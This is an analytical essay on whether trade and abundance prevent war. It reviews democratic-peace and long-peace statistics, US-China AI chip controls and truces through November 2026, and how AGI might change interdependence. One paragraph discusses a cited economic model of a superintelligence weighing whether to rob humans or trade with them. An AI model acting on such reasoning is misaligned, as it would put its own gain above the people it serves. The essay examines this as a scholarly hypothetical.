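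A regression cannot estimate a finite effect for a category that never has a conflict, so Mousseau and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of contracts. They studied international crises from 1961 to 2001 rather than militarized disputes, which may include incidents that no leader intended. Neither democracy nor free markets had a significant effect once they included contracts. Dafoe had objected that the earlier finding removed only 26 percent of democratic pairs from the democratic peace, and that a strict enough definition of democracy also produces a category with no conflicts.

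Dafoe, Oneal and Russett made the strongest attack in 2013, in response to another of Mousseau's papers, *The Democratic Peace Unraveled*. They found that he had miscoded the outcome and used a misleading measure of democracy. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, they also found that more than 90 percent of the values of his main variable were statistical estimates he had used to fill in missing data. They then ran 144 versions of his analysis and found substantial support for the democratic peace even after controlling for life insurance.

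Mousseau (2018), in *Grasping The Scientific Evidence*, replied with new tests, one of which used the method for missing data that his critics had recommended. He again found that contracts explained the democratic peace, and reported an effect more than ten times as strong as the one scholars had credited to democracy. *Correction to text* (Mousseau 2018) soon reduced that ratio to about two. In the revised figures, an increase of one standard deviation in contract intensity reduces the odds of a deadly dispute by 60 percent. The same increase in democracy reduces them by 28 percent when contracts are left out. Mousseau still found no effect of democracy after controlling for contracts.

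A 60 percent effect would be very large, but so much of the evidence relies on estimated values that the figure deserves little confidence. Life insurance is also most common where people are well off, have savings and trust their courts, so a regression probably cannot separate the effects of contracts, wealth and good government using a few decades of data from the same group of countries.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

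Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to produce the whole democratic peace by itself, which avoided the argument over which controls to include. The method dates from the 1950s, when some scientists suggested that a gene might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers, so to explain the difference, the gene would have had to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which seemed unlikely.

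They found that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among democratic pairs as among other pairs to explain the peace between democracies. That figure is for full-scale war and uses one of their measures of democracy. For militarized disputes of every severity, the cause would have to be only about two and a half times as common, because democracies threaten and harass each other fairly often. High income meets this lower threshold, since it was more than four times as common among democratic pairs. But it still fails as an explanation, because a hidden cause must also be strongly related to peace, and across all pairs income was only weakly related to disputes.

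Gartzke's finding of opposite effects among neighbors and distant states could help explain that weakness, because the two would largely cancel in a worldwide average. So wealth almost certainly does not account for the absence of war between democracies, but it may still reduce fighting over land. Nobody has shown that wealth makes states less willing to fight in general, and the abundance argument depends on that claim.

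### Whether the long peace is long enough

No two great powers have fought a general war against each other since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the long peace in 1986, and several writers soon took it as a sign of permanent change. In *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), Richard Rosecrance argued that West Germany and Japan had shown that a country could gain more by trading than by expanding. John Mueller attributed the change mainly to attitudes. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he argued that war between developed countries was disappearing, as dueling and slavery had once people came to find them repellent. *Apparent decline of war*, a news report from 2011, noted that yearly battle deaths had fallen by more than 90 percent since the late 1940s.

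Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) gave the idea its widest audience. According to a note on the debate published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Pinker argued that violence had declined, mostly since 1945, but that the decline was uneven and could reverse. He attributed it partly to commerce and strong states. Critics often read him as claiming steady progress instead.

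People have mistaken a temporary lull in war for a lasting decline before. In 1857, soon after the Crimean War, the English historian Henry Buckle wrote that war had clearly become rarer, and he called Britain's forty years of peace before that war "a circumstance unparalleled" among leading countries. The historian Azar Gat, cited in *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, counts two long periods of great-power peace in the nineteenth century, the second of which ended in 1914. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb concluded that wars are so far apart that a few decades of relative peace are statistically meaningless, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research.

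Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, set out the most detailed version of this argument, which he had first published in 2018. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. On average a new one began every 1.91 years, and the timing looked random. The sizes of the larger wars followed a power law:

probability of a war with x battle deaths ∝ x^−1.53

Under this law, wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Most wars are fairly small and a few are enormous, so long quiet stretches will happen even if the underlying danger never changes.

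Clauset then simulated many histories in which wars started when they did in reality, but their sizes were drawn at random from the whole record. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. The real record has five large wars from 1940 to 2003, and 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of happening in any hundred years.

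Bear Braumoeller was equally skeptical. In a passage from his book *Only the Dead* (2019), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he wrote that the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. He found no decline in how deadly wars become once they start. In *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Reiter (2020) agreed that war between states did not become rarer during the Cold War, and added several postwar conflicts that the standard data set misses.

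Other statisticians do find changes. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) detected them around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also in the 1830s and 1994. The PRIO note calls Braumoeller's case for an unchanging distribution of war sizes weak, because failing to find a difference between two periods doesn't prove that they are the same. Clauset accepts much of this. His tests can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

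Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers adjust their counts of wars and deaths. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline in war deaths from 1947 onward after adjusting for world population, but none in the raw number. Clauset warns that dividing by the number of pairs of states is even more misleading. Fifty countries form 1,225 pairs and 190 countries form 17,955, so a constant number of wars would look like a 93 percent fall in wars per pair. Adjusting for population makes sense for estimating a person's risk of dying in a war, but it is less useful for judging whether governments have become more reluctant to start one.

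Clauset's large wars also include many that no two great powers fought against each other, such as the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. The abundance argument is mainly about great powers, so their record deserves a separate calculation. They fought each other seven times between 1815 and 1945: in the Crimean War, in the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, and in the two world wars. If such wars start at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in t years is

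e^(−rate × t)

The table applies this formula to the 81 years since 1945, and the equivalent formula for small numbers of wars to the other rows.

| What counts as a war | Earlier record | Later record | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any war between great powers | 7 in 130 years | 0 in 81 years | 1% |
| The same, counting Korea | 7 in 130 years | 1 in 81 years | 7% |
| World wars only | 2 in 130 years | 0 in 81 years | 29% |
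| Large wars between any states | 19 in 117 years, to 1939 | 5 in 64 years | 5% |
| The same, leaving out 1914–1939 | 9 in 91 years, to 1913 | 5 in 64 years | 39% |

Korea belongs in the table because American and Chinese troops fought there, and Reiter and his coauthors also list the Soviet Union as a participant. The percentages all exaggerate the evidence somewhat, because people chose 1945 as the starting point after seeing how peaceful the following decades were. Still, ordinary wars between great powers have probably become rarer. There is much less reason to think that wars on the scale of the one that began in 1939 have, and those would do most of the harm. The world as a whole is hardly more peaceful than it was in the century before 1914.

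Recent years have not strengthened the case for optimism about peace. Reiter pointed out in 2020 that the world had gone 17 years without a clear war between states, the longest such stretch since before Napoleon, but Russia invaded Ukraine less than two years later.

### Nuclear weapons, American power and wealth

If great-power wars have become rarer, wealth is only one of several possible reasons. The Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, and Britain, France and China had also tested one by 1964. Over the same years, the United States formed alliances with Western Europe and Japan, world trade recovered, and incomes grew faster than ever before. To separate the effects of these changes, a statistical study needs cases in which one happened without the others, and the great powers since 1945 provide very few.

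| States and period | Trade with each other | Nuclear weapons | American role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European great powers, 1871–1914 | Heavy | None | None | Long peace, then general war |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–1991 | Very little | Both | Rival | No declared war |
| France and West Germany, 1949–1990 | Heavy | France, from 1960 | Protector of both | No war |
| India and Pakistan, since 1998 | Very little | Both | Mediator | A limited war in 1999 |
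| United States and China, since 1980 | Heavy | Both | Rival | No war |

The Cold War is the clearest case against crediting trade with most of the peace between great powers. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little and never fought a war against each other. Gaddis even listed their economic independence among the reasons for the long peace, because it gave them fewer occasions to quarrel. Nuclear deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation, and Soviet and American leaders plainly feared nuclear escalation during the Cuban missile crisis. Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War was frightening enough without nuclear weapons, but memories of the First World War had not prevented the Second.

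Nuclear weapons do not prevent every war, however. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and Reiter credits American mediation with limiting escalation between them in 1999 and 2002. American power could also explain much of the peace in Western Europe, but it coincided with trade and democracy there, including between France and West Germany.

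These causes also affected one another. American protection made it safer for allies to open their markets, trade made them richer, and some of that wealth paid for armies and nuclear arsenals. Peace also helped economies grow. A regression can therefore give a wrong estimate of trade's effect whether or not it controls for American alliances. In *Only the dead*, Braumoeller (2019) attributes peaceful periods mainly to international orders, meaning shared expectations that let countries act together. The Western order after 1945 included both alliances and open markets, so his explanation does not separate their effects either.

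Among nuclear powers, the potential losses from escalation can far exceed the economic ones, so trade may add little to deterrence. Thoenig estimates that disrupted trade would add about 2 percentage points to what the United States would lose in a war with China. If that war had a one-in-five chance of becoming nuclear, and a nuclear war would destroy half of American consumption, the expected nuclear loss would be 10 points. Trade could matter more in a naval standoff or a dispute over exports, where neither government expects the other to use nuclear weapons.

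## Trade as leverage in the US-China AI rivalry

The United States and China both expect large gains from AI, and each controls supplies that the other needs to build it. Since 2022 each has restricted those supplies to pressure the other, and each has pulled back when the consequences became too damaging. In early December 2026 a truce was holding, although the United States had just tightened its controls again.

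### Chokepoints in the AI supply chain

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gave its name to this kind of pressure, the use of control over a network or supply chain to coerce those who depend on it. The paper disputed the liberal view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that dependence in global networks is mostly mutual and so makes coercion less effective. Nye had argued, for example, that states are less likely to launch cyberattacks when their computer systems are entangled with the target's, because the damage could spread back to them.

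Farrell and Newman argued that large networks tend to grow around a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut its adversaries off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information about whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Both require domestic laws that let the government give orders to the companies running the hub. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system banks use to transfer money. On the internet, the United States could only collect information, because it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

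The AI supply chain has hubs in several countries. American companies, led by Nvidia, design the most capable AI chips. Most of these companies have their chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. China refines most of the world's gallium, which some specialized chips and radars require, and most of its rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery.

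| Stage | Who controls it | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the most capable AI chips | United States | Nearly all |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | All commercial sales |
| Capacity to make logic chips below 10 nanometers | Taiwan | 69% (2022) |
| Rare earth refining | China | 91% (2024) |
| Primary gallium production | China | 99% |

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated Taiwan's share and expected it to fall to 47 percent by 2032 as new American factories opened. The rare earth figure comes from the International Energy Agency, and the gallium figure from The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

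Washington can control foreign-made chips because every high-end chip has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, as *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains. But it still needs help from its allies. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the United States held its chipmaking advantage jointly with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan. He thought the question was how long they could keep it before China learned to make the technology itself.

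A chokepoint can give a country great leverage over a partner that buys very little from it. The United States imported about $170 million of rare earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of its output. Most statistical studies of trade and conflict divide trade by output, so their measure of this dependence would be close to zero. Yet when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, carmakers ran short of magnets and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

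### Controls and truces since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* called the restrictions the most expansive export control action in decades and judged that they were meant to slow China's chip development dramatically, if not freeze it. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits. On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued tighter rules.

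China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and for more kinds of graphite that December. When the United States widened its chip controls in December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers.

The dispute escalated in April 2025, when President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods and stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had made less powerful to meet existing US export limits. China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. The two governments agreed in May to cut tariffs, and in July the US government said it would let H20 sales resume, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

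In late September 2025 Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm. *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (Axios, 2025) cited a lobbyist for technology companies who said that tracing ownership records would hold American firms back just as the administration was urging an all-out effort on AI. On October 9 China announced much broader rare earth controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to suspend their newest controls for a year. China then also suspended its ban on selling gallium and the other minerals to the United States.

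In December 2025 Trump agreed to license sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, but still withheld the newer Blackwell generation. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* called the H200 six times better than the best chip then available to China.

Chinese companies can also benefit from American AI without buying chips. One way is distillation, in which they train their own models on the output of American ones. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) this way, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but think these campaigns saved the companies a great deal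 of time and money. They advised American firms to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks.

If the agencies are right, China can copy some of the results of computing power it cannot buy. That weakens the chip controls, but it also gives Chinese developers another American product to depend on, the models themselves. American companies can watch who uses their models (a panopticon) and can try to cut off access (a chokepoint), although the chokepoint is not very secure.

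The United States and China formally extended their truce on November 9, 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A week later Washington issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires data centers anywhere to get a license before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of computing power, roughly that of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

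This could close an important Chinese route to advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The effect will depend on enforcement. Data centers must now find out who owns their customers, which gives Washington information as well as control.

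China called the rule a violation of the truce and warned of countermeasures. But on November 24, three days before its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end, China extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, when the rest of the truce also ends. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient but still had "many options".

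The American government has also held back to protect its relationship with China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department attributed the text of the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

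These retreats suggest that mutual dependence restrains economic warfare. China's mineral controls helped push Washington into the 2025 truce, and both governments have since passed up chances to retaliate. Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, because he is preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027. But a truce gives each country time to find other suppliers, after which it will have less reason to hold back.

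### What officials expected from AI

US officials knew the controls would cost American companies sales. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Biden had approved them by early 2022, after his staff weighed the risk to Nvidia and the need to press allies to cooperate. The officials believed that America's lead in AI was at stake and that this lead was critical to national security.

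National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan explained the administration's thinking in a speech that September (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk, *New Chip Export Controls Explained*).

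Some officials expected much more from AI than better weapons. Graham Webster interviewed several of them for *WIRED*, and Farrell quotes his findings in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Key officials thought AI was approaching one or more thresholds that could give a country major military and economic advantages. Some thought AGI, or a system that could improve itself, might be close. The key officials judged that keeping China from getting there first was worth the lost exports and the damage to relations. Farrell suspects that the idea of self-improvement mattered most, because the first country to build such a system could expect its lead to keep growing.

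This reasoning is awkward for the abundance argument, because the more wealth officials expect from being first in AI, the more of today's trade they will give up to get it. Suppose a control costs the United States 10 in lost exports and raises its chance of winning a lasting lead in AI by 5 percentage points. If that lead is worth 100, the expected gain is 5, which is less than the cost. If the lead is worth 1,000, the expected gain is 50, and the control is worth imposing.

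Drexler hoped that leaders who foresaw great abundance would prefer sharing it to fighting over it, but Biden's officials foresaw large gains and chose to compete harder. This is only a partial test of his argument, because they were thinking about an advantage over China, and there is little sign that they expected an expansion large enough to satisfy both countries. Still, it shows that expecting a great deal from AI is not enough to make leaders cooperate.

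The case for the controls also depends on forecasts of AI progress. In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the main argument for selling China more chips was that AI progress had plateaued. Rapid progress during 2026 has undermined that premise. The 2026 rule is based on narrower concerns, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

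### The search for strategic autonomy

Both governments have responded to these pressures by trying to depend less on each other. In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths and called for more self-reliance. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its sale again. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

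In their book chapter *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) of RAND argue that AI will frustrate such efforts. They describe a "geopolitical AI stack", the layers of capability a country needs to gain power from AI. Few countries can build all the layers, so middle powers that hope to catch up may fall further behind. Even the leading powers will continue to rely on foreign resources and partners, and will find it hard to turn an advantage in AI into dominance. They conclude that governments should manage dependence instead of trying to escape it.

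The supply chain supports the argument that trade prevents war for now, since the United States would need years to replace Taiwanese factories or Chinese refineries. But mutual dependence is reassuring only if both sides expect supplies to continue. Copeland's theory implies that dependence may make a government more dangerous if it expects to be cut off. And if AI greatly speeds up engineering and mining, it might become much easier for each country to build the parts of the supply chain it lacks.

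Trade can also cause resentment while making both countries richer. A commentary published by the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) cites the "China shock". Imports from China brought the United States large gains overall, but they displaced workers in particular industries, and the resulting anger fed protectionism. AI could also raise total wealth unevenly.

### Taiwan's chips as deterrent or prize

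China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's leaders have called its chip industry a "silicon shield", arguing that China and the rest of the world need its factories too much to risk them. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would stop those factories from operating, because they rely on constant supplies and technical help from Europe, Japan and the United States. Brooks gave the same reason for doubting that conquering an advanced economy would be profitable.

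Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 16.7 percent and America's by 6.7 percent in the first year, partly by cutting off advanced chips. Taiwan's chip industry may also deter an attack because the United States has more reason to defend the island while it needs Taiwanese chips. New chip factories in Arizona will gradually weaken that reason.

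This is good evidence that a war would be damaging, but we can infer little from it about whether chips have influenced Beijing. China also refrained from invading Taiwan for nearly four decades before TSMC opened in 1987. American naval power is a simpler explanation for much of that time, and it still matters today.

Critics of the chip controls worry that they remove a reason for restraint. If Chinese companies can't buy Taiwan's best chips, China loses less if the factories stop. It might even gain relative to the United States, which would lose more. Suppose an attack would destroy the factories, and the United States would lose 40 units as a result. China would lose 30 without the controls but only 10 with them. If Beijing values each unit of American loss as much as half a unit of its own gain, the destruction would leave it 10 units worse off without the controls and 10 better off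 with them. This example leaves out all other losses from a war, but it shows how the controls could turn the loss of the factories from a deterrent into an incentive to attack.

In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-linked research center in China, said that if the United States imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must seize TSMC. Japan attacked in 1941 after an embargo cut off its oil, and the oilfields it captured could still produce, but China probably could not get chips from captured factories. It would therefore have more reason to deny the chips to the United States than to try to run the factories itself.

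There is little direct evidence that the controls have made an attack more likely. China held some of its largest exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the controls began, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island. China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan. Mainland China and Hong Kong took about half of the island's chip exports in 2023. Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips abroad depend on Taiwan too, because TSMC makes most of those chips. The November 2026 rule could therefore reduce China's interest in keeping TSMC's factories safe.

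Chips are probably a secondary consideration for Beijing, whose claim to Taiwan is decades older than the island's chip industry. Both arguments may still be right that access to Taiwan's chips gives China somewhat more to lose from an attack, and that losing this access somewhat weakens the deterrent.

### Coercion short of war

These controls are consistent with the claim that trade makes war less likely. Farrell and Newman cite Thomas Wright's argument that states unwilling to fight each other directly may still use every measure short of war. A government that withholds chips or gallium may do so because it considers war too damaging. Data sets of militarized disputes would not record an export ban, so two countries could look peaceful in them while doing each other serious economic harm.

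Nuclear deterrence could also explain the peace, so the evidence for trade would be stronger if records showed either government rejecting a military option because of the commerce it would lose. Leaders retreated from tariffs and export controls for that reason in 2025 and 2026, but this is a much smaller concession than giving up a claim to Taiwan. If the two countries succeed in replacing each other's supplies, a future crisis over the island will be a harder test, because both will have less trade to lose.

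## Whether advanced AI would keep the conditions for commercial peace

The United States and China hold back from cutting off trade with each other partly because each would need years to replace what the other supplies. AGI and capable robots could reduce that time. They could also change what a country gains by conquest, what governments still want, and who inside a country has the power to stop a war.

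### Machines that can make nearly everything

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how self-sufficiency might lead to war. In one scenario, robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Some governments give up trade even where it would still be more efficient, because they value sovereignty more. Countries begin to treat one another as expendable, and each one's preparations for war alarm the rest. The paper presents this as a danger to avoid, not as a forecast.

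The classic reply is that a country gains from trade even if it is better than its partner at making everything. Suppose an hour of machine time in country A makes 10 chips or 20 motors, while an hour of work in country B makes 1 chip or 4 motors. A gives up half a chip for each motor it makes, while B gives up only a quarter of a chip, so B has a comparative advantage in motors. If B spends 100 hours making 400 motors and sells them to A for 150 chips, it gets 50 more chips than it could have made in that time. A saves 5 hours, because making those chips takes it 15 hours and making the motors would have taken 20.

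Losing those 5 hours would matter to A if it had 100 hours of machine time, but hardly at all if it had a million. B would lose a third of its chips either way. Comparative advantage guarantees only that both sides gain something from trade, while commercial peace requires that both would lose a lot if trade ended. Such lopsided trade gives A leverage over B but little reason for restraint.

Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, worries that most of the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer could end up like B. They might go on selling machines, suits and holidays, but their exports would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy. He expects many of them to respond by protecting home-grown AI, which would leave them with even less to offer, since the leading countries have no use for a second-best AI supply chain. He thinks they would do better to make things that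 frontier AI needs.

Countries with advanced AI would still need to trade for some things, including raw materials. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects design, analysis and other knowledge work to become very cheap while land, energy and physical resources stay limited. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that prices are relative, so if computers, robots and human labor become cheaper, housing, energy and food may become more expensive by comparison. A country with plenty of robots but little copper would still have to import copper.

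If robots end trade in skilled work but leave trade in ores and fuel, countries will still need one another, but mostly for things an army can capture. This dependence is less reassuring than the kind it would replace. Japan depended on foreign oil in 1941, and it went to war for oilfields it could seize and run.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how far self-sufficiency could go. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. AGI might make growth speed up as an economy expands, because a country could spend its output on building more machine workers, which would produce more output to spend. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

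Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets the pace. The larger economy always grows faster. The table applies the formula to two blocs that don't trade with each other and that start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
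| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula reaches infinity during year 17, so it can apply only until growth runs into physical limits. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

After 15 years the smaller bloc is two and a half times as rich as it was, the kind of gain Drexler hopes will reconcile rivals. But its share of world output has fallen from 40 to 14 percent. If military power follows output, this is the rapid decline that, in Powell's model, gives a state a reason to attack early. Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

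Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it withdrew from trade, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

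A country that produced more than half of world output would still do so if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, as Forethought accepts it might. Output could fall that far because no country is self-sufficient. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the most advanced lithography machines before it could produce more of the best chips. Instead of ending trade suddenly, the leading country could threaten to do so to win better terms, or withdraw gradually so that its output never fell.

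How much a break in trade would hurt a country depends on how quickly its economy could recover. An economy cut to a third of its size needs about 32 years to regain its old level at 3.5 percent growth a year, but only about 19 months if output doubles every year. Fast growth could therefore weaken the deterrent effect of lost trade long before any country became self-sufficient.

This calculation probably makes a break look too easy, because it assumes that growth continues at the same speed afterward. A country that lost access to advanced chips would lose the input that drove its fast growth. Nineteen months is also a long time to be weak if a rival has lost less or prepared better. Mutual dependence might therefore restrain governments most in the early years of an AI boom, when they still need each other's chips and materials to keep it going.

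Forethought itself is more persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. American AI systems would be most valuable when combined with factories, workers and materials, which are mostly outside the US. American companies would compete to sell AI that could, for example, teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales and keep its companies' methods secret, which Forethought thinks would take a large, coordinated effort.

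This is a good reason to doubt that one country will dominate, but a weaker reason to expect lasting interdependence. Germany would need American AI to get its first advanced robots. Once it had robots that could build and improve themselves, the two countries would need less from each other. The spread of technology could leave the world with many roughly equal countries that have little to lose by quarreling.

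### What a conqueror could take

Brooks argued that conquering an advanced economy brings little profit because its wealth depends on skilled people. *AGI & War*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI would remove this protection. People now receive most of the value an economy produces, and they are hard to control, so the United States gains more by trading with Mexico than it could by occupying it. If machines could do the same work at very little cost, people would live on income from property, and property is easier to steal. A conqueror could take the land and resources and replace the population's labor with its own AI.

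Suppose country B earns 100 units a year, 60 from wages and 40 from property, and occupying it would cost 60. If a conqueror can collect all the property income but only a quarter of the wages, it gets 55 and loses 5. If machines take over most of the work, so that wages fall to 5 and property income rises to 95, the conqueror collects about 96 and gains about 36.

That assumes the conqueror captures the machines in working order, which would be difficult. A data center needs steady power, cooling and replacement parts, and its owners can erase the software before they leave. Chip factories are even more delicate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If B's defenders could destroy three quarters of its property income, the conqueror would collect about 25 and lose 35.

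Remote locks on machines could give their owners the protection that skilled workers have now. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence deciding whether to rob humans or trade with them. It cannot steal what people have not yet produced, so if they threaten to produce only enough to live on, a patient superintelligence does better by paying them in advance. The same threat can protect a conquered population, but only while its work is valuable to the conqueror. If the conqueror's machines can do all the work, people have no valuable labor to withhold. But an exiled government that held the only codes to its country's robots could still bargain by withholding the codes.

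Fragile wealth is a poor reward for conquest, but it is easy to sabotage. A government that only wanted to stop a rival's AI project could damage the data center without capturing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions whether China would be likely to sabotage American AI projects, and whether there is precedent for states sabotaging private companies. If such attacks are cheap and hard to trace, this fragility could encourage them.

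Another good reply to *AGI & War* from the abundance side is that a conqueror could build the same things at home. Forethought estimates that after AGI, a country's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. Capturing an equally large rival with everything intact would also double the conqueror's stock, so a successful war would gain it about one year's growth, and few governments would risk a major war for that. When economies doubled every 30 years, the same conquest was worth 30 years of growth.

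But no one can make more land or ore, and defenders can't destroy a copper deposit. The danger *AGI & War* describes would therefore be greatest late in an AI expansion, when robots were plentiful and growth was limited by the space and materials available for more of them. Drexler and Hassabis would look beyond Earth for both. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dwarf all others. Forethought is unsure whether the first country to get there could keep others out. If that country could, abundance would give states a more valuable prize to divide than any they have had before.

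### Wants that growth cannot satisfy

In *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he considers the promise that AI will bring social harmony through abundance as false as earlier visions of abundance. He argues that conflicts of interest will continue, so people will still have reasons to misuse AI.

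Tyssedal relies on the economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), Hirsch's term covers not only status and relative power but any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term, or that gets worse as more people have it. Examples include Old Master paintings, houses in quiet suburbs and leadership jobs. Access to these goods depends on a person's rank in income or education, so growth that makes everyone richer only raises the price.

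International rivalries are similar. Suppose two powers compete for influence over a small state beside an important strait. One can spend 60 a year on aid and bases there, and the other 50. If both become a thousand times richer, they can spend 60,000 and 50,000, and the first still wins. Hirsch thought such competition was often worse than zero-sum, because people put ever more effort into competing for the same few places. Arms races follow the same pattern.

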